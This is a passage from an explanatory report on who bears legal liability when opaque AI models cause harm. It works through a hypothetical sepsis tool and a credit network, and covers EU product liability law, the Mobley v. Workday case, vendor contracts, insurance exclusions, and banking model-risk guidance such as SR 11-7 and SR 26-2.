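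The one-in-five chance is the weak point because nobody can measure it. The hospital will argue that it could not have guessed which of hundreds of drugs to check. But its doctors know that beta blockers slow the heart, and heart rate kept appearing in the explanations on the tool's screens. Those explanations may therefore have weakened the hospital's position by showing its staff the one fact that should have worried them.

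In medical cases, courts usually ask what other competent practitioners do, so a hospital that didn't test a tool is less likely to be held liable if few other hospitals test the tools they buy. But common practice does not always decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable because its tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though carrying radios was not yet general practice.

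German company law has a more precise test for when directors may rely on someone else's advice, and Fresz and colleagues apply it to AI. Under a 2011 ruling, directors must choose a qualified and independent expert, give that expert full information, and check the advice for plausibility. The rule protects companies from careless directors, but it also seems a sensible standard for hospitals' duties to patients. A vendor's card fails the test because a company selling a product is not an independent expert on it.

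Fresz and colleagues say the plausibility check means examining the advice for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, not just comparing its conclusion with experience. Since explanation methods may be incorrect, they suggest using several, but warn that methods can agree and still be wrong. In the sepsis case, every method could have correctly identified heart rate, but the staff needed to know that the model had no input for medication, which a ranking of its inputs does not show.

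The patient also has to prove that the delay caused the injury. Suppose 20% of patients treated promptly suffer lasting kidney damage, compared with 40% of those treated late. Of every 40 patients injured after late treatment, 20 would have been injured anyway. The probability that the delay caused this patient's injury is exactly 50%, so the claim fails in a court that requires proof that the delay "more likely than not" caused it. Some American states would instead compensate the patient for losing a chance of recovery.

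### What the vendor should have warned about

An American patient suing the vendor would probably claim failure to warn. A product can be defective if its maker knew or should have known about a risk and a reasonable warning would have reduced it. The vendor can't plead ignorance if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. Courts disagree about whether software by itself is a product, so the patient would probably claim negligence too.

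The patient could instead challenge the model's design, but that is harder if the tool does more good than harm. Suppose staff caught 70% of cases in both groups before the hospital bought the tool. The tool then catches 36 more cases a year than staff did among other patients, and 6 fewer among those on beta blockers. Fresz and colleagues describe a similar dispute over self-driving cars. Some lawyers would call a car defective if it causes an accident that a human driver would have avoided, while others object that this test ignores the accidents the car prevents.

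A warning on the card would have avoided most of this dilemma. If staff had known to disregard low scores for patients on beta blockers, the hospital could have kept the 36 extra cases and used its old methods for those patients. The omission is therefore easier to condemn than the model itself.

The vendor might invoke the learned-intermediary rule, under which makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices need only warn the doctor, who decides what is right for the patient. The rule would protect a vendor that had told the hospital about beta blockers, even if nobody told the patient, but not one that had warned nobody.

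The rule also assumes that a doctor reads the warnings and chooses the product. Here a purchasing department chose the tool, and perhaps no doctor ever opened the card, so a court might refuse to apply the rule. But if no doctor opened the card, the vendor could argue that a better one would not have prevented the harm. Some states presume that doctors would have followed an adequate warning, which leaves the vendor to prove otherwise.

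The developer is the hardest party for the patient to hold liable, and the patient may not know that it exists. American courts generally hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product. If the developer told the vendor that the model ignored medication, it has probably done enough to avoid liability.

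### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects without requiring European patients to prove that the vendor was careless. According to the European Parliament, the directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules it replaces, unless an update later modifies them substantially.

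The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, including in its instructions, how it might foreseeably be used, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A card that recommends the tool for all adult patients would count against the vendor. A warning would help, but the directive's recitals state that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor can't escape liability by listing every conceivable failure.

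If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose the evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The patient can meet this threshold without access to the model if the SHAP explanation shows that the tool gave a low score because of heart rate and the patient was on beta blockers. But the hospital must have kept that explanation, and Fresz and colleagues recommend storing explanations in case of later disputes.

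The directive then makes proof easier with several presumptions, all of which the vendor can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- The court presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect.
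- The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely.

The last presumption matters most for models that nobody can fully describe. The recitals give having to explain an AI system's inner workings as one example of excessive difficulty for a claimant. The patient therefore doesn't have to prove which of many possible models would produce that score and that explanation.

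Updates extend the vendor's liability. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from its own update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update while the product was still under its control. If another hospital reports the beta-blocker problem and the vendor does nothing, the vendor remains exposed to liability. According to Fresz and colleagues, German tort law also requires manufacturers to monitor their products, issue warnings and adapt software to new knowledge about risks. They add that a manufacturer is not excused merely because it could not foresee how its AI would behave in a particular situation.

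The vendor and the developer of a defective component are each liable to the patient for the whole loss, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. A company can become liable just by putting its brand on someone else's system, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains for businesses that sell AI agents. But the hospital counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the tool. Otherwise, the patient has to prove under national law that the hospital was negligent.

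The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination alone, so it would not cover a wrongly refused loan. The applicant would have to seek compensation under the GDPR or discrimination law, or prove negligence in a country that allows such claims for financial loss.

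### The withdrawn directive and late national laws

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the system's output. Those powers would have helped people with negligence claims, including the patient suing the hospital and perhaps a refused applicant suing the lender. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

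Some politicians want to revive the withdrawn proposal. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split among lawmakers and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This is a good argument against exempting AI from liability, but the new product rules already treat an AI system much like a charger. They leave out claims against operators and claims for lost money.

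The new product rules also depend on national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so until Austria passes its law, a patient there would have to rely on the old law or sue the state for its delay. Courts must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

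### When the vendor answers as the operator's agent

American discrimination law offers another way to sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, but federal job discrimination laws also cover "any agent" of an employer.

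Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on that basis in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning depended on which function the employers had handed over, regardless of whether a person or a program performed it. Rejecting candidates is a core function of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools did so. But if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent.

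Lin also asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool which rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that without agency liability, it seemed nobody would be liable. She called this "the very gap" that the agency rule exists to fill.

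The ruling is limited because Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, and dismissed his claim that Workday itself intended to discriminate. Her reasoning also depends on the wording of employment law, so it does not automatically extend to credit. But Regulation B defines a creditor to include anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which might cover a vendor that scores and rejects applicants. That definition would be harder to apply to the vendor in the running example, which licensed a network that the lender runs with its own threshold.

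The case has since grown. In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed people aged forty or over to join a collective action on age discrimination (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

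In the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to certify classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that each employer configures the tools and decides whom to reject, and that for most members there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained do not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

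The missing evidence is partly a result of two earlier rulings. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice, and mentioning the testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" did not waive that privilege. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, because under its contract the customers own that data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of those customers had responded to the applicants' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

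A vendor can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias and keep the results secret. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. This is sensible for a company that expects to be sued, but it makes the documentation less useful to everyone else. The applicants can still run their own analysis if they get the data. A buyer has more leverage because it can refuse to sign until it sees the results.

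### How contracts move the loss

The contract between the hospital and the vendor largely determines who ultimately bears the cost of the patient's damages. Suppose the hospital pays the patient $2 million, and a court would hold the vendor 70% responsible. If the contract doesn't address liability, the hospital might recover $1.4 million from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital bears the remaining $1.8 million.

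| Clause | What it does for the hospital | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that the software performs as documented | The vendor pays if the tool catches fewer cases than the card reports | The tool did catch 80%, and the card made no promise about beta blockers |
| Liability cap | Nothing; it protects the vendor | The hospital bears everything above the cap |
| Indemnity | The vendor covers patients' claims against the hospital | The cap may apply to it, or it may exclude clinical decisions |
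| Change notice | The vendor announces updates in advance | The hospital has to retest after each one |
| Audit right | The hospital or its expert can test the model | The vendor may withhold tests that it ran for its lawyers |

The usual warranty discourages disclosure, because a vendor can promise less by writing less on its card. A vendor that tests for beta blockers and reports a 60% detection rate has warranted that figure, while one that never tested has made no such promise. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to demand contractual assurances. The hospital could go further and require the vendor to list the groups it has tested, disclose any group for which the tool performs below an agreed level, and confirm that it knows of no others.

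A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause. Large companies can also use contracts to move losses onto individuals. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from their AI agents, and Europe's product rules would not help them because the losses are financial.

### Insurers are stepping back

For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses from AI because they did not mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes one for general liability policies that removes cover for any injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Insurers worry that one faulty system can produce thousands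 of identical claims at once, and they have little past data to price the risk.

Under this wording, adding an explanation could put coverage at risk. The sepsis model produces a number, which may or may not count as a "response". If the vendor adds a language model that turns the SHAP values into a paragraph for the nurses, the tool clearly generates content. If a nurse then delays treatment after reading that paragraph, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the faulty prediction came from the older model.

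The hospital would normally claim for a patient's injury under its professional liability policy, which this form does not change. General liability insurance would not usually cover a lender for refusing loans either. But the hospital's professional policy may be unclear about AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes.

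*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force and finds no replacement cover from state-licensed insurers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by selling cover, but his concern is reasonable. A vendor without insurance may also be unable to pay the hospital an indemnity, even under a well-drafted contract.

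### Who should bear the loss?

Economists who study liability often argue that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many failures, that is the vendor. If 200 hospitals each spend $50,000 looking for the beta-blocker problem, they spend $10 million, while the vendor could look once and tell all of them. The vendor also knows what data the model was trained on, can retrain it, and hears about failures from every customer. Making the vendor pay gives it a reason to investigate groups missing from its model card, and offsets the incentive the usual warranty gives it to leave behaviour undocumented.

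The case for holding the hospital liable starts with its decision to use the tool. The hospital knows its own patients, sets the threshold and decides how far staff may rely on a score. A vendor cannot test every combination of patients and settings. If a hospital could always pass the loss on, it would have little reason to run even a simple check. The patient also knows which hospital treated them, and the hospital is more likely to be able to pay than a start-up with few assets.

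Each argument fails as the only rule. If only operators pay, a vendor can conceal a fault and leave the customer liable, or leave nobody liable, as in Judge Lin's example. If only vendors pay, a hospital can ignore a warning on its own screens. It seems better to make both liable to the patient, then divide the loss according to what each could have discovered. The vendor should bear most of the loss for a weakness that would appear in any hospital, such as the missing input for medication. The hospital should bear most of it if its own threshold caused the harm, or if it knew about the weakness and kept using the model. If a party withholds test results, the resulting uncertainty should count against it, much as it already does under the EU's presumption of defect.

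Liability might deter some hospitals from using tools that save lives on balance, such as one that catches 30 more sepsis cases a year, especially if the hospitals can't get insurance. But hospitals already face liability for drugs and equipment and still use them. A patient harmed by a tool also did not choose it or agree to bear that harm for the benefit of others.

The prospect of being sued gives the lender much less reason than it gives the hospital to look for behaviour that its documents omit. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses may pay a few hundred dollars more in interest elsewhere, which is too little to justify hiring an expert to examine a neural network. Even if the lender and vendor would both be liable in principle, they can expect few such claims unless applicants can sue as a group, as Mobley is trying to do.

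## What does model-risk guidance ask of banks and insurers?

Bank supervisors tell banks how to test the models they rely on, including those they buy, because a bank that misjudges who will repay can lose enough money to fail. This guidance gives lenders a reason to examine their models even if no one sues.

### Models as simplifications

The best-known text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The two agencies described a model as a simplified representation of real-world relationships. They considered simplification inevitable because those relationships are complex, and deliberate because it focuses attention on what matters for the task. A bank therefore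 has to know what its model leaves out. Even a sound model can do damage if the bank uses it for something its designers did not intend.

Model-risk guidance is mostly about how well the lender's network represents the way people repay their debts, rather than how well the refusal letter represents the network. But the agencies' definition of a model also included the component that turns its estimates into useful information, and they wanted validators to check that reports drawn from the model's output were accurate and complete. Although they probably had managers' reports in mind, reasons for refusal are also drawn from the model's output, so a cautious lender would have had its SHAP software validated along with the network.

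The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who have a reason to look for a model's faults and limits, the skill to find them and the influence to get the model changed. The agencies did not trust a model's users to do this alone, because users seldom question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending department whose bonuses depend on loan volume is unlikely to object that a model approves too many people.

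Under SR 11-7, validation had three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: the validator examines the design, the choice of inputs and the data behind the model.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank keeps checking that the model works as intended while customers, products and markets change.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, such as how many borrowers defaulted.

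The agencies also made the board of directors ultimately responsible for the bank's approach to model risk. Each model was to have an owner, normally in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its use and performance. In the running example, the owner would be someone like the lender's head of consumer credit. Banks were to demand that vendors disclose test results and known limitations, but each bank still had to validate its own use of the product.

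### The American guidance since April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text with a much shorter one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but changed much of the surrounding guidance.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
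|---|---|---|
| Intended banks | All those the agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Meaning of model risk | Adverse consequences, including financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Accountability | The board ultimately, and an owner for each model | Clear roles, which the bank defines |
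| Periodic review | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Vendor models | Bank should obtain evidence, test results and limitations from the vendor | Bank should develop an understanding of the design, data and performance |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 26-2 is more realistic about neural networks. A validator can examine the economic theory behind a simple pricing formula, but a credit network has no such theory. The agencies now accept that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical in such cases. They do not define these measures or set a minimum fidelity for them, so a validator could file an average SHAP summary of the lender's network as evidence of soundness, even though the vendor's other candidate model had the same summary and refused different applicants.

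Comparing a model with another model has a similar weakness, because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In 2011 the agencies warned banks to interpret a close match with caution, in case it gave them "a false degree of comfort". They left that warning out of the new text, along with the advice to vary several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions.

The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, and say the principles still apply. The lender should learn what it can about the network's design and development data, then monitor its results. This puts pressure only on the lender, because the vendor is outside its supervisor's remit. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's regulator concedes that validators may have to rely on the best available information, whereas the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says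 a firm must not treat a vendor's model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Under the Emirati standard, the lender probably could not use its network at all.

The narrower definition of model risk may matter most for applicants. If the network refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant goes without a loan and the bank misses a small profit. The applicant's loss is not a financial consequence for the bank, and the definition no longer includes damage to the bank's reputation.

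The OCC withdrew three other documents on the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). One covered models that help banks comply with money-laundering law. Another was a 2021 handbook for OCC examiners, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say required a judgement about whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The third was 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, with an appendix on legal compliance. American national banks therefore have less official guidance on explaining credit models than they had a year ago.

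### What supervisors can still act on

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 that barred examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this was less of a change than it sounds. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

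Four months later, the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Under the final rule, summarised in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely to harm them or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The rule took effect on 2 November.

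Suppose the lender is a bank with $4 billion in consumer loans, and the network underestimates defaults by two percentage points without anyone noticing. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the error costs it $40 million. Examiners could treat the lack of testing as unsafe if that sum is material for a bank that size. Now suppose the network predicts defaults well, but faulty software has put the wrong reasons in 3,000 refusal letters. The bank has lost almost nothing, so the practice is not unsafe under the new rule, even if its controls were poor.

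The letters would still violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that examiners can issue a formal finding for a violation of banking-related law without showing material harm. The agencies intend to do so only for "substantive" violations, such as systemic ones, and 3,000 wrong letters would seem to qualify. But examiners would first have to discover the error, and a bank that never tested its software would have no test results to show them.

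The rule's definition does not apply to individuals. Crowell & Moring explain that officers and directors are still judged by the courts' older test, which is whether someone's imprudence exposed the bank to an unusual risk of losing money. Material financial harm need not be likely. The lender's chief risk officer, who signed off a network that nobody at the bank could examine, could therefore in theory face action over conduct that would not count against the bank itself. This is a strange result, but it gives the person who signs a reason to ask for better evidence.

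Other supervisors have more freedom. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, and neither binds the states. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, most of them far below the $30 billion mark. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. A small bank that uses the vendor's network may therefore get harder questions from its state examiner than from a federal one.

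### The gap for generative AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because the technology is new and changing quickly, so banks have to choose their own controls for it. The lender's credit network is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance covers it. But if the lender used a language model to turn SHAP values into a refusal letter, the guidance would not cover that step, even though the model's output could easily include a made-up reason.

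In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list no such request up to 2 December. Regulators have meanwhile been questioning banks privately but have not yet told them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

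On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners. It covers "Super Intelligence", the OCC's term for AI since a recent executive order. The framework extends to credit decisions, but the OCC says it is more applicable to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to classify a system's risk. The OCC also recognises that opaque systems can make outcomes harder to explain and breaches of the law harder to detect. Examiners can now raise these points with a bank, but the framework creates no new expectations for banks, so the bank is free to decide what to do about them.

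### Britain, Canada and the insurance supervisors

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is more specific about who is responsible. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects each of these banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. British regulators can fine such managers personally. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly supervised a supplier during a computer migration that went badly. That case did not involve a predictive model, but a manager who accepts a vendor's model card without question is in a similar position.

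The PRA defines explainability as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it treats a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity, which leads to closer scrutiny. The PRA also wants users and other stakeholders to know a model's merits and limitations.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and explicitly includes AI. It assigns responsibility to defined roles, such as a model's owner, reviewer and approver, rather than to one named executive. The 2023 draft went further on explainability than most guidance by expecting validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model.

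The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) published a paper on AI in July 2025. It explains how existing international principles apply to AI and creates no new ones. The IAIS wants someone within each insurer to be clearly accountable for setting expectations, so that a system's output is explainable, fair and unbiased. Supervisors should require insurers to explain outcomes meaningfully, especially where a system materially affects customers or solvency. The paper suggests several ways to manage a system that is hard to explain, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise:

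- An insurer could use SHAP or LIME alongside the system, while recognising their limits.
- It could use the complex system only to challenge and refine a traditional model, or switch to a simpler one if the risks are high.
- It should make sure that a system which becomes unreliable in unfamiliar conditions fails safely or passes the case to a person.
- If no method explains the system well enough, it should consider stronger data management and human oversight, and document them.

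The IAIS also says that explanations should suit their audience. Its example for a customer attributes 40% of the "impact" on a car insurance premium to driving history, 30% to the vehicle and 20% to location. This is easy to read, but a customer could misunderstand it. A driver who pays $1,200, when the average is $1,000, might expect a perfect record to save 40% of the premium, or $480. If the percentages are shares of the difference from the average, which is what SHAP divides up, driving history accounts for only $80 of the $200 difference, and a perfect record might not save even that much.

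### Why complex models struggle to comply

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. They compared model-risk guidance from Britain, Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, including SR 11-7 but not its replacement. Few of the documents mentioned explainability, but most contained requirements that assumed it. Banks were expected to document a model's logic, validators to judge whether its concept was sound, and directors in many countries to understand the models well enough to question them.

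A deep neural network makes all of this difficult. It has thousands of parameters or more, sometimes more than there are training data points, and their effects don't simply add up. No one can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. The paper cites research suggesting that people can follow at most about seven rules at a time, so even a complete written description might not help a director much. Large language models can also give different answers to the same question, because they choose each word partly at random.

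Supervisors want the strictest testing for the riskiest models, and a model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier. The requirement to understand a model is therefore most demanding for the models that are hardest to understand. Bank capital rules also require estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch regulators have noted that an AI model's result can seem counterintuitive and turn out to be more accurate.

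Explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME do not solve the problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses. An explanation may misdescribe the model's actual decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, fail to hold for a wider population, or seem plausible while being misleading. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The lack of a measure of correctness seems the most serious of these problems for a supervisor, because it makes the others hard to detect. The paper suggests that banks might use several methods, partly to serve different audiences. This may help customers and engineers, who ask different questions. It is less useful to a validator when the methods disagree, since Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners mostly settle such conflicts by an arbitrary rule or not at all.

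Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that a bank may sometimes have good reason to use a model it cannot fully explain. They would make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by comparing their performance in a range of scenarios. A supervisor could then waive part of the explainability standard if the complex model was clearly and significantly better, the shortfall was limited and the use was not too risky. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards:

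- The bank, and perhaps an outside tester, would often check that the model gave stable results under varying conditions.
- Staff would monitor its outputs, and the bank would tighten its data management and human oversight.
- An automatic circuit breaker would stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations.
- For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

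For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, one suggestion is to either allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk or set a stricter minimum for the results.

These safeguards are attractive mainly because most of them check what the model does, so they do not depend on whether SHAP describes it correctly. For instance, the lender could install a circuit breaker that halts automatic decisions if the daily refusal rate jumps from 20% to 35%, without knowing what caused the jump. But a circuit breaker does not help an applicant who received a misleading letter. The paper notes that existing model-risk guidance does not explicitly cover a firm's responsibilities towards the customers its models affect, and argues that the guidance should.

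### What a validator would test at the lender

Suppose the lender hires a validator who can run the credit network as often as necessary but cannot see the vendor's code. SR 11-7 is no longer in force, but it remains the more useful manual for this job. The validator could start by varying inputs together. In the earlier example with two risk factors, model A added two separate penalties while model B penalised only the combination, and both gave the same SHAP values. If $f(1,0)$ is the score with only the first factor present, the joint effect is

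$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

For model A this is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, and for model B it is $2 - \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, so four runs are enough to distinguish two models that look identical in a refusal letter.

With forty inputs, the validator could choose one alternative value for each and test every pair. That takes 821 runs per applicant: one for the original data, 40 for single changes and 780 for pairs. A thousand applicants would require 821,000 runs, which is manageable for a network of this size. The test would narrow down how the network might behave, but it would miss effects that involve three inputs at once or appear only at values the validator did not try.

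The validator would then compare predictions with repayments. Say the network predicted that 5% of a lender's 20,000 borrowers would default, and exactly 1,000 did. The total matches only because the errors in two groups cancelled out. Of the 2,000 self-employed borrowers, 140 defaulted instead of the predicted 100, while 860 salaried borrowers defaulted instead of 900. If defaults were independent, chance alone would keep the self-employed number between about 81 and 119 in 95% of cases. Defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the true range is wider, but the validator would still need to explain the 40 extra defaults.

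Waiting two years to count defaults would be too slow for a new model. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested early-warning measures to supplement the full comparison of predicted and actual outcomes. For a lender, these could include payments missed in the first three months.

The vendor's spring retraining needs a separate test. The 2011 guidance recommended running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. The validator could also compare the two versions' decisions. If each version refuses 2,000 of the same 10,000 applicants, but only 1,700 people are refused by both, the update has reversed the decision for 600 people. The overall refusal rate would be unchanged, and a letter from either version would look normal.

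The lender has no record of cases where staff overrode the model, a source of evidence that the 2011 guidance recommended. If staff regularly approve people a model would refuse, and those people repay, the model probably needs revision. Because the lender automatically refuses everyone above its threshold, nobody tests whether a refusal was right.

The guidance is weakest for refused applicants, who most need it, because the lender sees which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. The validator can get some evidence from credit bureaus, which the 2011 guidance mentions as a source of comparison data. Suppose 500 refused applicants soon borrowed elsewhere and only 6% defaulted, when the network had predicted 12%. The threshold may be too strict, or the network may overestimate risk near the threshold, although the applicants who found another lender were probably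 better risks than those who did not.

Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 specifically calls for comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups, though a thorough validator could do so. A network can predict defaults accurately, behave stably and pass every test described here, yet still refuse minority applicants twice as often as other applicants. Whether the lender checks for this depends on discrimination law.

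### How the duties compare

Most of the legal duties arise when an organisation refuses, misleads or injures someone. Model-risk guidance applies as soon as a bank starts to use a model, so following it can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. But in the United States, a bank can ignore the guidance without breaking any rule.

| Source of the duty | Who owes it | To whom | What triggers it | Standard | What can follow |
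|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The controller, which may be the company that supplies a decisive score | The person affected | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Orders, fines, compensation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The operator | The person affected | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | A clear and meaningful explanation | Penalties under national law |
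| EU Race Equality Directive | The provider of the service | People treated worse or put at a disadvantage | Unequal treatment or unequal effects | No direct discrimination, and a justification for unequal effects | Compensation and other national remedies |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender | The applicant | A refusal or worse terms | Specific and accurate principal reasons | Damages, orders, penalties |
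| Public law | The public authority | The person affected | A decision about someone's liberty, property or rights | Reasons and a fair chance to answer, varying by country | A court overturns the decision or limits use of the model |
| FTC Act, section 5 | The company that makes a claim | The public, through the FTC | A misleading claim or omission that affects choices | A reasonable basis for the claim | Orders, with penalties for breaking them |
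| Negligent misrepresentation | Whoever makes the statement | Those meant to rely on it | Reliance that causes a loss | Reasonable care | Damages |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The public, through the state's Attorney General | A false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Good faith and reasonableness | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
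| Negligence | The operator or the vendor | The person harmed | Harm caused by carelessness | Reasonable care | Damages |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, including the maker of a defective component | The person injured | An injury caused by a defect | The safety people are entitled to expect | Compensation without proof of carelessness |
| SR 26-2 | The bank | Its federal supervisor | Use of a model, mainly at large banks | Sound practice in proportion to the risk | Nothing by itself; action over unlawful or unsafe practices |
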